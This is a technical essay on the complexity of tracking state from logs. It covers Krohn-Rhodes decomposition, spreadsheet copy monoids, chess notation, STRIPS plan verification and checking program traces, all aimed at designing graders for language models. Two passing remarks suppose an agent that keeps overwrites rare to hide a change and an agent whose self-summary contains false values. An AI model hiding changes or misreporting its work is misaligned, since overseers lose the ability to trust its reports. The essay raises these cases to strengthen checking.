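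Copies must lose at least one cell's original content, but they can produce any result that does. This follows from a theorem John Howie proved in 1966. *Diagram monoids and Graham-Houghton graphs* (2014) restates it as follows. Every function from a finite set to itself that merges at least two elements is a product of idempotents that each merge just one pair. These idempotents are exactly the single copies. Of the 6⁶ = 46,656 origin tables for six cells, 720 are permutations. Copies can produce all the other 45,936, and an empty log produces the permutation that changes nothing.

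Howie later showed that half of the possible copy instructions are enough. East, Gadouleau and Mitchell (2017) describe the condition in *Structural aspects of semigroups based on digraphs*. The chosen instructions must include one for each pair of cells, in either direction, and a chain of instructions must lead from every cell to every other. For six cells, 15 of the 30 possible instructions can do everything that all 30 can.

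### Sheets that allow only some copies

Most real sheets are more restrictive than this. *The maximal subgroups and the complexity of the flow semigroup* (Horváth, Nehaniv and Podoski, 2017) determines which groups arise for every possible set of allowed copies. East and colleagues independently determined when none arise. The table gives the main cases for n cells, where n includes any scratch cell.

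| Allowed copies | Largest group inside the monoid | Non-solvable from |
|---|---|---|
| In one direction, never back | Trivial | Never |
| Between neighbours in a row | Trivial | Never |
| Between neighbours in a ring | Rotations of n − 1 contents | Never |
| Between a central cell and each of the others | All permutations of n − 2 contents | 7 cells |
| Between any two cells | All permutations of n − 1 contents | 6 cells |

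The first case is common. A summary sheet that takes values from an input sheet and never writes back contains no groups, however many cells it has. In a row where cells copy only from their neighbours, contents can't pass each other, so the updates preserve order and the monoid is aperiodic, as with a ticket's escalation level. In a ring, contents still can't pass each other, but they can travel all the way round.

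The central cell in the fourth case could be a clipboard, if the log lists "copy" and "paste" as separate entries. To swap two cells, the user would also need a spare cell, because copying the second value would erase the first from the clipboard. The spare cell raises the threshold to seven.

Suppose each cell in a block of two rows and three columns can copy only from the cells directly beside, above or below it. The block then works like a sliding-tile puzzle, where the gap is the cell whose contents can be lost. The largest group consists of the 60 even permutations of the other five cells' contents, so the group isn't solvable.

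These thresholds apply only to copying, and arithmetic updates can require fewer cells. Suppose a log consists of the entries "add A1 to B1" and "add B1 to A1", and the task is to find the last digit of each cell. There are only 100 states, but the two updates generate a group of 720 functions. Modulo 5, they generate a non-solvable group of 120 functions, so two cells are enough to make the problem NC1-complete.

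### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

Most update monoids contain both groups and overwrites. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, shows how the two can fit together. It states that every finite monoid M *divides* a *wreath product* M₁ ≀ M₂ ≀ … ≀ M_k, where each component is either the flip-flop or a finite simple group that divides M. A group is *simple* if its only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial group, so it can't be split into layers.

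A monoid M divides a monoid N if we can get M by taking a subset of N that contains the identity and is closed under composition, then treating certain elements of that subset as equal. N can then simulate M, though possibly with more states than necessary.

A wreath product is a one-way chain of machines. The first machine reads only the log. The second reads the log and the state of the first, the third reads the log and the states of the first two, and so on. No machine receives anything from the machines after it. For two machines in states z₁ and z₂, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, write the effect of an entry as

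(z₁, z₂) → (z₁·m, z₂·φ(z₁)).

The entry applies a fixed update m to the first machine and an update φ(z₁) to the second, where z₁ is the first machine's state just before the entry.

DeDeo (2011) points out in *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* that the theorem is asymmetric. There are many irreducible kinds of reversible update, because there are many simple groups, but everything irreversible, however complicated, breaks down into flip-flops.

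### A dial with two buttons

A dial with positions 0, 1 and 2 is a small example of the whole construction. "Advance" moves it forward by one, from 2 back to 0, and "reset" puts it at 0. Its monoid has six functions, three that rotate the dial and three that send it to a fixed position.

The first machine in the chain is a counter g that counts advances modulo 3 and does not change at a reset. The second is a memory r with three possible values. Advances leave r unchanged, and a reset sets it to −g modulo 3. The dial's position is always g + r (mod 3), because an advance adds one to the sum and a reset makes it zero.

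| Entry | Counter g | Memory r | Position g + r (mod 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Advance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Advance | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Reset | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Advance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Advance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6. Reset | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7. Advance | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The counter is the simple group C₃. The memory only overwrites its contents, so two flip-flops can store its three values. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) describes the Krohn-Rhodes theorem in terms of larger parts like these, as a chain of machines that each only permute or only reset their states.

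The dial also illustrates division. The chain has nine combined states, three for each position of the dial. Its wreath product contains 3 · 4³ = 192 functions. The counter can advance by 0, 1 or 2 places, and for each of the counter's three states, the memory can either keep its value or store one of three values. The two buttons generate only 12 of these functions. If functions that have the same effect on the dial's position are treated as equal, the 12 reduce to the dial's own six.

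The support ticket with an owner and a backup has a similar chain. A two-state counter records whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and two memories hold the names. "Set owner" writes to the first memory if the number is even and to the second if it is odd. "Set backup" does the opposite, and a swap changes only the counter. In the five-entry log at the beginning, entry 1 writes Ana to the first memory, entry 3 writes Ben to the second, and entry 5 replaces Ben with Ana. The log has two swaps, so the owner is in the first memory, which still holds Ana.

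For two spreadsheet cells and a scratch cell, the six possible copies generate 22 functions. These contain six two-element groups, each with a different copy as its identity, and no larger groups. The factors are therefore C₂ and flip-flops. With four cells and a scratch cell, the largest group is S₄, which breaks down into three factors C₂ and one C₃. A non-solvable factor, the group of 60 even permutations of five cells, first appears with five cells and a scratch cell. The records with two or four cells in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* are therefore solvable, even those the paper assigns to its hardest class.

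### What the theorem leaves open

By the theorem, any simple group that divides M must also divide at least one component of every chain for M. So no chain of flip-flops and two-state switches can track the dial. For free copying among six cells, every chain needs a component that the group of 60 even permutations divides.

The chain is not unique, and the list of components doesn't determine the system. DeDeo's example is a counter modulo 4 made of two switches, where the state of the first determines whether the second flips. Two independent light switches have the same components but lack that connection. Both systems are solvable, so the difference doesn't affect the complexity class.

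The chain may also be very long. *Tight Bounds on the Complexity of Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* (Maler and Pnueli, 1990) proves exponential upper and lower bounds on its size. A counter that stops at both ends, like the ticket's escalation level, is an extreme case for the standard way of building chains. Yet Liu and colleagues can track it with two attention layers, however many levels it has, so a long chain doesn't show that a problem is hard for a transformer.

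*The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of a Graph* (2026) defines the *Krohn–Rhodes complexity* of a system as the minimum number of group layers in its chain when any number of flip-flops is allowed. It is 0 for aperiodic systems and 1 for the dial. Horváth and colleagues proved that it is n − 2 for free copying among n cells, so six cells need four group layers. This matches the four stages at which five, four, three and two contents survive and can still be permuted.

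For decades nobody knew whether an algorithm could compute the Krohn-Rhodes complexity of every finite system. In *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata* (2024), Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling presented a proof that one can. This number is of limited use for sorting tasks into AC0, ACC0 and NC1, because a solvable system may have a much higher complexity than a non-solvable group, which has complexity 1.

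### A test for a set of updates

One can find the class of a task with a fixed finite set of states by listing the monoid and looking at its groups, without constructing the chain.

1. Write each kind of entry as a function. Origin tables are enough for copies. For other updates, list the new state for every old state.
2. Start with "change nothing". Compose every function found so far with every kind of entry, until no new functions appear.
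3. Compute the powers f, f², f³ and so on of each function f. If they always settle on a single function, the monoid is aperiodic and the word problem is in AC0.
4. Otherwise, find the groups. Each has an idempotent e as its identity, and the largest group around e consists of all functions f for which ef = fe = f and some power of f equals e.
5. Check whether each group is solvable by taking commutators repeatedly. If all of them are, the word problem is in ACC0. If any isn't, the word problem is NC1-complete.

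Groups with fewer than 60 elements can skip the last step because they are all solvable.

For six cells, step 2 produces at most 46,656 functions. Composing each with the 30 possible copies takes about 1.4 million operations, which any laptop can do quickly. The limit rises to about 17 million functions for eight cells and 10 billion for ten. If the updates do more than copy, the functions must act on the states themselves, and n states allow nⁿ functions. The updates often generate far fewer. The example with last digits has 100 states, which allow 100¹⁰⁰ functions, but its two updates generate only 720.

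Free software can do most of this work. The Semigroups package for GAP, a computer algebra system, lists the elements of a monoid, analyses its structure and tests it for many properties. GAP can also check whether a group is solvable. Anyone who wants the chain can use SgpDec, another GAP package, which DeDeo used and which implements the standard construction. Liu and colleagues call the decomposition non-constructive, which is fair for the original theorem but seems too pessimistic for small systems.

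For logs that contain only copies, Horváth and colleagues found an even faster algorithm that determines the groups directly from a diagram of the allowed copies. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows in the diagram.

The result of the test can be hard to guess. DeDeo studied registers of a few bits that shift by one place at each step and fill the gap with a combination of the old bits. A register that only takes in new bits from outside contains no groups, because its old bits are soon shifted out. A three-bit register has only eight states, but with two kinds of input and feedback through a single XOR gate, which tests whether two bits differ, it contains a simple group with 168 elements. The register's word problem is NC1-complete.

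### The question can make the task easier

The test shows how hard it is to find the combined effect of all the updates, but a grader may only have to answer a simpler question. Each yes-or-no question about a log has a smallest monoid sufficient to answer it. Nowak and colleagues include the standard proof that this monoid always divides the update monoid. Having to answer only a yes-or-no question can therefore put a task in an easier class, but never in a harder one.

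For example, suppose a log contains swaps among five cells as well as comments that change nothing. Finding the final arrangement is NC1-complete. But if the question is only whether the final arrangement is an even or odd permutation of the original, the grader can count the swaps modulo 2 and ignore which cells they affect. This problem is in ACC0, as is tracking whether a light switch is on or off. To find the total of the five cells, the grader doesn't need the log, because swaps don't change the total.

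Even a question about a single cell has the whole of S5 as its smallest monoid. Suppose the question is whether the number that started in A1 is in A1 at the end. For any two different rearrangements f and g, there is a cell x whose contents f moves to some cell y and g moves somewhere else. If we add lines before the rearrangement that move the number from A1 to x, and lines after it that move the contents of y to A1, the number ends up in A1 with f but not with g. The monoid therefore has to keep every pair of different rearrangements distinct.

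Adding other kinds of entry can also make an easy question hard. If the log may contain "enter 0 in A1", the total of the cells depends on which number the 0 replaced, so a grader has to track the arrangement.

### Logs that mix overwrites and swaps

Many logs contain both swaps and new values. Suppose each line of a log about m cells has probability p of overwriting a randomly chosen cell with a new value, and otherwise swaps two cells. A grader can find where a final value came from by following it backwards through the log. Swaps move the value, but it is always in exactly one cell, so each line has probability p/m of being the one that wrote it. On average, the grader must go back m/p lines.

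With eight cells and one overwrite in ten lines, m/p = 8/0.1 = 80. About 72 of these 80 lines are swaps. If the swaps are random, each has a one in four chance of involving the cell that holds the value, so the value has moved about 18 times since someone entered it. Finding the origins of all eight values takes longer, because the grader has to go back to the oldest. The average is

(m/p)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) ≈ 217 lines.

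The chance that a particular value is more than t lines old is (1 − p/m)^t, or 0.9875^t here. The last 530 or so lines are enough to find all eight values in 99% of logs, and using the last 1,000 fails in fewer than one log in 30,000. These line counts don't grow with the length of the log, so for any fixed error rate above zero, a constant-depth circuit can compute the values from the last few hundred or thousand lines and ignore everything before them. For random permutations without overwrites, by contrast, a typical log is as hard as the worst one. The proof of this relies on a disguise that doesn't work for logs with overwrites, because nothing can cancel an overwrite.

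DeDeo found a related effect in small circuits with random errors. Over short periods, the errors could give a circuit larger groups than it would otherwise have, but over long periods they destroyed all the groups.

But overwrites don't change the worst case. The probability p describes how people usually use the sheet, which could also produce a log of 10,000 swaps and no overwrites. If any two cells can be swapped, the monoid still contains all permutations of eight contents, so the word problem stays NC1-complete. Even 80 lines, most of them swaps, may be too many for a model that answers without written reasoning.

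A test writer can keep overwrites rare on purpose, and so could an agent that wants to hide a change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* draws the number of overwrites in each mixed record from a range of 1 to 64, however long the record is. With eight cells and 64,000 updates, even the maximum of 64 overwrites gives p = 0.001, and a value survives for about 8,000 updates on average if the log is long enough.

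## Chess games and action plans, where the notation decides the difficulty

A chess move clears one square and puts a piece on another, so the record of a game resembles a spreadsheet log of copies and overwrites. In the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which chess programs use to communicate, "a6a8" means that whatever stands on a6 moves to a8. Long notation also names the piece, so the same move becomes "Qa6–a8" if the piece is a queen. Finding the final position is in AC0 with the extra letter and NC1-complete without it. This gap is proven, because AC0 circuits can't compute parity.

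### Swapping pieces on the back rank

Merrill and colleagues study the task of finding the final chess position from a starting position and a list of moves, each given only as a source square and a target square. If any move is illegal, the correct output is a null result. They prove that this task is NC1-complete by converting any sequence of rearrangements of five items into a series of chess moves.

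The five items are a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the same moves work whichever piece is on each square. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves, and after each one White moves a piece from a1 to b1 or back.

| Black's move | Piece that began on a8 | Piece that began on c8 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a8 | c8 |
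| a8a7 | a7 | c8 |
| c8c6 | a7 | c6 |
| a7c7 | c7 | c6 |
| c6a6 | c7 | a6 |
| c7c8 | c8 | a6 |
| a6a8 | c8 | a8 |

White's piece is back on a1 after its six moves, so the next swap can begin. The same pattern swaps any two of the five pieces, because the squares in front of them are empty. Any rearrangement takes at most four swaps, or 48 moves counting both sides. Rearrangements that need fewer swaps can be padded with idle blocks, in which Black moves the piece on a8 to a7 and back three times. Every rearrangement then has its own fixed sequence of 48 legal moves, and a circuit can translate a log by looking up each sequence separately.

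The final board does not show the full arrangement, because the four queens look the same, but it does show where the rook is. As with the number in cell A1 of the spreadsheet, deciding whether one item is back where it started is already as hard as tracking all of S5. Tracking the board is therefore at least as hard as tracking S5, and it is in NC1 because there are finitely many chess positions.

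Merrill and colleagues note that the starting position can arise in a normal game and that all the moves are legal, but they ignore draws. Under the official rules, a game ends automatically once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Each swap takes six moves per side, so the game would end during the thirteenth swap at the latest. The hardness result is about how pieces move, and no tournament game could last long enough to illustrate it.

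### Naming the piece

Merrill and colleagues remark in a footnote that standard notation may make tracking easier. Long notation shows most clearly why naming the piece helps. The next table repeats Black's six moves for three different starting arrangements.

| UCI | Rook on a8, queen on c8 | Queen on a8, rook on c8 | Queens on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a8a7 | Ra8–a7 | Qa8–a7 | Qa8–a7 |
| c8c6 | Qc8–c6 | Rc8–c6 | Qc8–c6 |
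| a7c7 | Ra7–c7 | Qa7–c7 | Qa7–c7 |
| c6a6 | Qc6–a6 | Rc6–a6 | Qc6–a6 |
| c7c8 | Rc7–c8 | Qc7–c8 | Qc7–c8 |
| a6a8 | Qa6–a8 | Ra6–a8 | Qa6–a8 |

The UCI record is the same in all three cases, so a reader has to know the earlier position to interpret it. In long notation, each entry writes fixed values to two squares. For example, "Qa6–a8" writes "empty" to a6 and "black queen" to a8. The last entry that names a8 determines what is on a8 at the end. The last-write circuit can find this entry for all 64 squares in parallel, and any square that no entry names keeps its starting value.

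With UCI, the last entry that names a8 shows only that the piece came from a6, so the reader must trace the piece back through a chain of searches, one for each move it has made, as with copied spreadsheet cells. In the swap games the number of searches grows without limit, because a piece makes three moves in every swap that involves it.

The letter Q doesn't show whether the queen is black or white. But the players take turns, so the colour depends only on whether the entry's number is odd or even. A circuit can have this built in, as it can for the rota that advances at every entry.

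Standard notation, which most players use, is shorter. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes it as the piece letter and the destination square, so the queen's move becomes "Qa8". The reader knows what is now on a8 but may need the position to work out which square became empty. For example, if White has rooks on a1 and f1, "Rd1" can mean the rook on f1 if a piece on b1 blocks the other one. If both rooks could reach d1, the player would write "Rad1" or "Rfd1". The "may" in the footnote is therefore appropriate. In the swap games, though, standard notation is enough to find the only black rook, which is on the destination square of Black's last rook move.

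*ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess, uses UCI because each string identifies a move without the board, so a program can easily check answers. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) also uses UCI, but its vocabulary of 77 symbols includes six for piece types, so it can express either form.

### Captures, castling, promotion and en passant

Some moves affect the board in unusual ways, but in long notation they still write fixed values.

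| White's entry | What it writes |
|---|---|
| Ra1xa5 (capture) | a1 empty, a5 white rook |
| O-O (kingside castling) | e1 empty, f1 white rook, g1 white king, h1 empty |
| e7–e8=Q (promotion) | e7 empty, e8 white queen |
| e5xd6 (en passant) | e5 empty, d6 white pawn, d5 empty |

A capture needs no special treatment, because the capturing piece overwrites the captured one. In UCI, White's kingside castling is "e1g1", which could also be an ordinary rook or queen move. For promotion, UCI adds a letter for the new piece, as in "e7e8q", so here even the short notation includes the value to write to the square.

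En passant is the only case where a piece disappears from a square that the entry doesn't name. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured as if it had advanced only one. Some players mark such captures with "e.p.", but a reader can identify them without the mark by looking one entry back. For example, the capture e5xd6 is en passant exactly when the previous entry was the pawn move d7–d5.

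The state includes more than the pieces on the board, because the legal moves also depend on the game's history. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes the state with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. Long notation makes these 11 easy to find as well. In a game from the normal starting position, White keeps the right to castle kingside as long as no entry has named e1 or h1. The number of moves since the last capture or pawn move is the distance back to that entry. The labels leave out the earlier positions that determine draws by repetition, but a constant-depth circuit could compute all of these positions in parallel and compare them.

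### Short chains in real games

Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million games from an online chess server, written in UCI notation. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right. On games between people, the largest models of each kind, with roughly 35 to 43 million parameters, scored between 99.95% and 99.99%.

These results don't contradict the hardness proof, since human games are short and look nothing like the swap games. In a game with 80 entries and 32 pieces, each piece moves 2.5 times on average, so a few searches are usually enough to trace a piece back to its starting square. The models may also have learned which positions are common.

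To test this, Walker and Lyons generated games of random legal moves. When they cut these to the lengths of human games, the largest models scored between 96.60% and 99.03%, but on the uncut games the best model reached only about 80%. One version of Gated DeltaNet fell from 98.71% to 61.19%, so long games were evidently hard even for a design that can in theory track any finite system.

The study doesn't show how much the piece letter would help, because every model was given the same notation. A study of action plans more directly compares two ways of writing the same events.

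### Plans as lists of added and deleted facts

A planning program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The standard way to describe such actions is STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, define a state as the set of facts that are currently true. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. It is legal in state *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*, and the new state is

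s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

For example, "move from the hall to room A" has the precondition "in the hall". The action deletes that fact and adds "in room A". A plan is valid if every step is legal and all the goal facts are true at the end.

Each step therefore writes "true" to some facts and "false" to others. To check a precondition, a grader finds the most recent earlier step that added or deleted that fact, or uses the starting situation if no step did. With F facts, a circuit needs at most F lookups before each step. It doesn't have to list the 2^F possible states, so it stays small even for plans with thousands of facts.

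The updates are also aperiodic. Any series of STRIPS steps acts like a single larger step with preconditions and fixed writes. If the writes contradict the preconditions, the series is illegal the second time. Otherwise, repeating it changes nothing. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, prove this for a single repeated action. So no STRIPS problem can have "press the button three times" as its only valid plan.

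This works because one illegal step invalidates the whole plan. The three help-desk rules that switched a ticket between open and closed relied on skipping any rule that didn't apply. The same rules would be illegal as plan steps in that order.

An ordinary program can check a STRIPS plan in polynomial time by executing it step by step. Plans can be harder to check for reasons unrelated to state tracking. In hierarchical planning, the steps must also result from breaking down a given task in permitted ways. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) prove in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking such plans is NP-complete, even if the order of the steps is given.

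### Checking every step at the same time

When we look up the last change, we assume that every earlier step took effect. If one of them was illegal, the check for a later step may rely on a situation that could never have occurred. The following plan is based on an example in Nebel and Bäckström's *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (1994). A robot starts in a hall with some coins and a low battery. There is a public phone in room A and a power outlet in room B.

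| Step | Preconditions | Last change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move from hall to room A | In hall | True at start | Passes |
| 2. Move from hall to room B | In hall | Deleted by step 1 | Fails |
| 3. Make a call with the coins | In room A, has coins | Added by step 1, true at start | Passes |
| 4. Recharge | In room B, battery low | Added by step 2, true at start | Passes |
| 5. Move from room A to hall | In room A | Added by step 1 | Passes |
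| 6. Move from room B to hall | In room B | Added by step 2 | Passes |

Steps 4 and 6 pass although the robot never reached room B. After step 2, the lookups place it in two rooms at once. The grader still correctly rejects the plan because step 2 fails.

Every plan with an illegal step fails at least one check. Suppose step k is the first illegal step. All the earlier steps were legal and had their listed effects, so the lookups give the true state just before step k, and the check for step k fails. If the plan has no illegal step, the lookups are right everywhere, including for the goal facts, and every step passes its check. The plan is therefore valid exactly when all the steps and all the goal facts pass, which one large AND gate can test.

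The earliest failed check also identifies the first illegal step, because all steps before it pass. The results after that point are unreliable, so a grader should ignore them.

The same argument applies to detecting illegal chess moves in long notation. For each entry, the circuit looks up the position just before it. It then checks that the named piece is on the source square, that the move follows the rules and that it doesn't leave the player's own king in check. The board has a fixed size, so these checks take constant depth.

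Nebel and Bäckström applied the idea to plans that fix the order of only some of their steps. For such plans, predicting whether a particular fact can be true after a particular step is NP-hard, even when the actions are very simple. But checking a whole plan takes only polynomial time if the effects of its actions don't depend on the state, because one can provisionally assume that every step will be legal and then check that assumption.

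The argument doesn't apply to a log that continues after a failed step. If a shop's software rejects one change and carries out the next, the first failed check is still correct, but the grader then has to continue from a state without that change. The guarded order statuses were easy for a different reason, which is that an order never returns to an earlier status.

### When an effect depends on the state

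Many planning languages allow *conditional effects*, such as "if the light is on, turn it off, and if it is off, turn it on". This brings back the toggle, so a grader has to count presses again. Höller and colleagues prove that STRIPS with conditional effects can describe every finite-state system, using one fact for each state. Each action deletes the current fact and adds the one for the next state. "Swap the people in rooms 1 and 3" can be an action of this kind, so with five rooms, checking plans can be NC1-complete.

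A conditional effect is harmless if its condition never changes. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose battery runs down when it picks up a heavy ball. No action changes a ball's weight, so "pick up" can be split into one action for heavy balls and another for light ones.

Sarrof and colleagues did the same for a condition that does change. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid toggles it and its direct neighbours. They replaced each press with a separate action for every on/off combination of the lights it affects. A corner press affects three lights, so it becomes eight actions, such as "press the corner when it is on and both neighbours are off". The whole grid needs 512 actions instead of 25. Each action has fixed effects, with the lights' previous state as a precondition.

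The researchers trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy on the longer plans was no better than chance with the original actions, but perfect with the split actions. The game was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the plan described each press.

This result needs some explanation, because finding a last write is outside C-RASP and transformers tend not to learn it reliably. The split actions have another useful property, which Sarrof and colleagues call *well-formed*. Every step really changes each fact it lists, so additions and deletions of a fact alternate. A fact is then true exactly when

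(1 if it was true at the start, otherwise 0) + additions − deletions = 1.

A transformer can check this by counting, without finding the last change. In a second test, the actions put coloured balls into bags or removed them. Models stayed accurate on long plans if no action could add a colour that was already in the bag or remove one that wasn't. When such actions were possible, accuracy fell as plans got longer.

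A log for a transformer that answers at once should therefore leave out entries that change nothing, such as saving the same address again. Many existing plans already meet this condition. According to Sarrof and colleagues, 70% of the domains in the learning track of a 2023 planning competition have problem generators that produce only well-formed tasks. Long chess notation does not quite meet the condition, because a capture removes a piece that isn't named in the entry. If the theory is right, adding the captured piece to the entry should make games easier to learn.

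### Logs of values and logs of operations

In each of these examples, the easy record stores the value that an update produced, and the hard one stores only the operation.

| Operation only | Class of the task | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| a6a8 | NC1-complete | Qa6–a8 |
| Toggle the hall light | ACC0, not AC0 | Hall light is now on |
| Swap rooms 1 and 3 (of five) | NC1-complete | Room 1: Cara, room 3: Ana |
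| Copy C1 into A1 (six cells) | NC1-complete | A1 is now 38 |
| Add 20 points (no upper limit) | TC0, not AC0 | Balance is now 80 |

For every record in the right-hand column, looking up the last write is enough.

Merrill and colleagues point out the same effect in stories about people and objects. If five people each have a coin and the text contains only sentences such as "Alice and Carl trade coins", tracking who has which coin is NC1-complete. A published test with a different format, in which a model tracks the contents of boxes, is not NC1-complete.

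Database administrators face this choice when they keep copies of a database on several servers. The main server sends the others a log of its changes. A *statement-based* log contains the commands, such as "add 20 points to every customer in Oslo", while a *row-based* log contains the new contents of each changed row. MySQL, a widely used database system, has offered both formats.

In a row-based log, the last entry for a customer's row shows its final contents. In a statement-based log, a grader has to know the old balance and whether the customer lived in Oslo at the time, and both may depend on earlier commands. But a statement-based log is just as easy to grade if every command sets a fixed value in a named row, such as "set customer 17's address to Elm Street".

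Storing values can make a log much longer. If 100,000 customers live in Oslo, one command becomes 100,000 row entries. In chess, specifying one of six piece types adds only log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per move.

### The work of composing and the need to check it

A record of values is easy to read because whoever wrote it has already composed the updates. This takes a chess player almost no effort, since the board shows which piece is on a6. A database likewise has access to the current row when it writes the log. But someone who has only the UCI record must do all the tracking to add the missing piece letters. If a constant-depth circuit could add them, the last-write circuit could then find the final position, and together they would solve the original task in constant depth. Asking a language model to rewrite a log in a better notation before grading it therefore helps only if the model can do that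 tracking, for example by working through the entries in order.

The named values may also be wrong. Suppose a balance starts at 60, and the log has three entries:

1. Add 20, balance now 80.
2. Add 10, balance now 95.
3. Add 5, balance now 100.

The last value is 100, but the correct balance is 95. A grader can find the mistake by checking each entry against the value in the entry before it. Entry 2 fails because 80 + 10 is 90, not 95. Entry 3 passes because 95 + 5 is 100. As with illegal steps in a plan, the grader can check all the entries at the same time and will always catch the first false value.

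A log with only new values, such as "balance now 95", gives a grader nothing to compare. If each entry gives both the old and the new value, the grader can notice a missing entry, because the old value won't match the previous new one. But "from 80 to 95" doesn't show that the customer should have received only 10 points. To catch that error, the grader also needs the operation in the entry. Long chess notation contains enough for a full check, because the letter in "Qa6–a8" must match the piece last recorded on a6.

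Who wrote the values matters most when the record can't be checked in this way. A database that logs a row after changing it has little opportunity to get the value wrong, but an agent summarising its own work may have lost track of the state. If a check finds a false value, the grader can no longer rely on the values after it. To find the true final state, the grader has to compose the remaining operations, which is as hard as if the log contained no values.

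## Program traces with printed values, where the working is shown

A common exercise for programming students and language models is to work out what a short program prints. Suppose a program sets five variables, a to e, to the values 1 to 5, and each later line rearranges these values. In Python, the line `a, c = c, a` swaps two values, and `a, b, c = b, c, a` moves three. A submission can give only the five final values, or it can give a trace that shows all five values after every line. The lines can generate S5, so working out the final values is NC1-complete, but a trace is much easier to check than the final values alone.

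### Checking a bare answer

With a fixed finite set of states, checking an answer is no easier than finding one, unlike in many puzzles such as sudoku. The five variables can end up in only 120 arrangements, so we can find the answer by running 120 copies of a checking circuit, each on a different arrangement, and seeing which copy accepts. The copies run in parallel, so this adds only a few layers of gates. A constant-depth checker would therefore give a constant-depth method for finding the answer.

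Even a checker for one particular answer would be enough to check any answer. Li and colleagues define the word problem as the yes-or-no question of whether a series of permutations composes to the identity, and this is already NC1-complete for S5. A grader can test any other answer by adding a line to the program that would turn the claimed arrangement back into the starting order, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The claim is right exactly when the longer program ends in that order.

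The argument fails if the number of possible answers grows with the problem. If a program searches for a factor of a 600-digit number, there are far too many candidates to try at once, but checking one takes a single division. The argument also assumes that the checker never makes mistakes. A language model that accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept about one of the 119 wrong arrangements as well as the right one. It might still be a useful grader, even though it couldn't single out the right answer.

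### Checking a full trace

The following trace has one mistake. In line 3, it moves three values around in the wrong direction.

| Line | Printed values of a to e | Correct values, given the previous printout | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | Passes |
| 1. `a, c = c, a` | 3 2 1 4 5 | 3 2 1 4 5 | Passes |
| 2. `b, e = e, b` | 3 5 1 4 2 | 3 5 1 4 2 | Passes |
| 3. `a, b, c = b, c, a` | 1 3 5 4 2 | 5 1 3 4 2 | Fails |
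| 4. `d, e = e, d` | 1 3 5 2 4 | 1 3 5 2 4 | Passes |

Each check involves only two printouts and one line of the program, so a circuit of fixed size can do it. A program with n lines needs n such circuits in parallel and one AND gate to combine their results. If the starting values are right and every check passes, each printout is right because the one before it is. Checking a full trace is therefore in AC0, even when the updates generate S5.

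The same method works for far harder problems. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard argument for every problem in NP. The proof of an answer is a written-out run of a machine, and each step changes only a few symbols, so a constant-depth circuit can check all the steps at once. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013) points out that AC0 circuits can do this checking even though they can't compute parity.

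A trace that contains a mistake can still show what later lines do. If all five values are different and the lines only rearrange them, any two full printouts determine the rearrangement between them. In the example, the printouts after lines 3 and 4 are both wrong, but together they show that line 4 swaps d and e. Applying this swap to the correct values after line 3 gives the right answer, 5 1 3 2 4. This would also work if a thousand correctly traced lines followed the mistake. It doesn't work with overwrites, because they can turn a wrong state and the correct one into the same state.

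Beyersdorff and colleagues use the same fact to build a circuit that takes any list of group elements and outputs a list of updates consistent with it. So if a submission supplies both the states and the lines between them, their agreement proves nothing about the program, and the grader has to take the lines from the program itself.

### Mistakes in traces that models write

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested CWM, a transformer trained on Python traces, on programs that rearrange five variables. The model had to write out each line and then the full state. Its accuracy fell sharply on programs longer than 64 lines. Most errors began when the model wrote a line that wasn't in the program and then computed the later states from the result. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, accuracy was 90% at 128 lines.

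If errors are equally likely at every step, getting 90% of 128-line traces entirely right means about one wrong state in 1,200. At that rate, a 1,024-line trace would be entirely right about 43% of the time. A grader with the same error rate would wrongly reject many correct traces, because one false alarm is enough to reject a trace. But it could repeat only the checks that failed, which takes little time.

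Some single steps are much harder for models than moving numbers around. Rahmani chose 15 text-editing functions that CWM applied correctly 95.3% of the time on average when given one at a time. When it had to apply five in a row, it was right only 25% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given about 79%. It made no mistakes on chains of five functions that didn't involve text strings. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization, since the same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours. A grader should run the code for steps like these.

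*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a grader that combines both methods. A program recomputes each calculation from the previous state, and a language model judges each step of verbal reasoning separately. The trace passes only if every step does.

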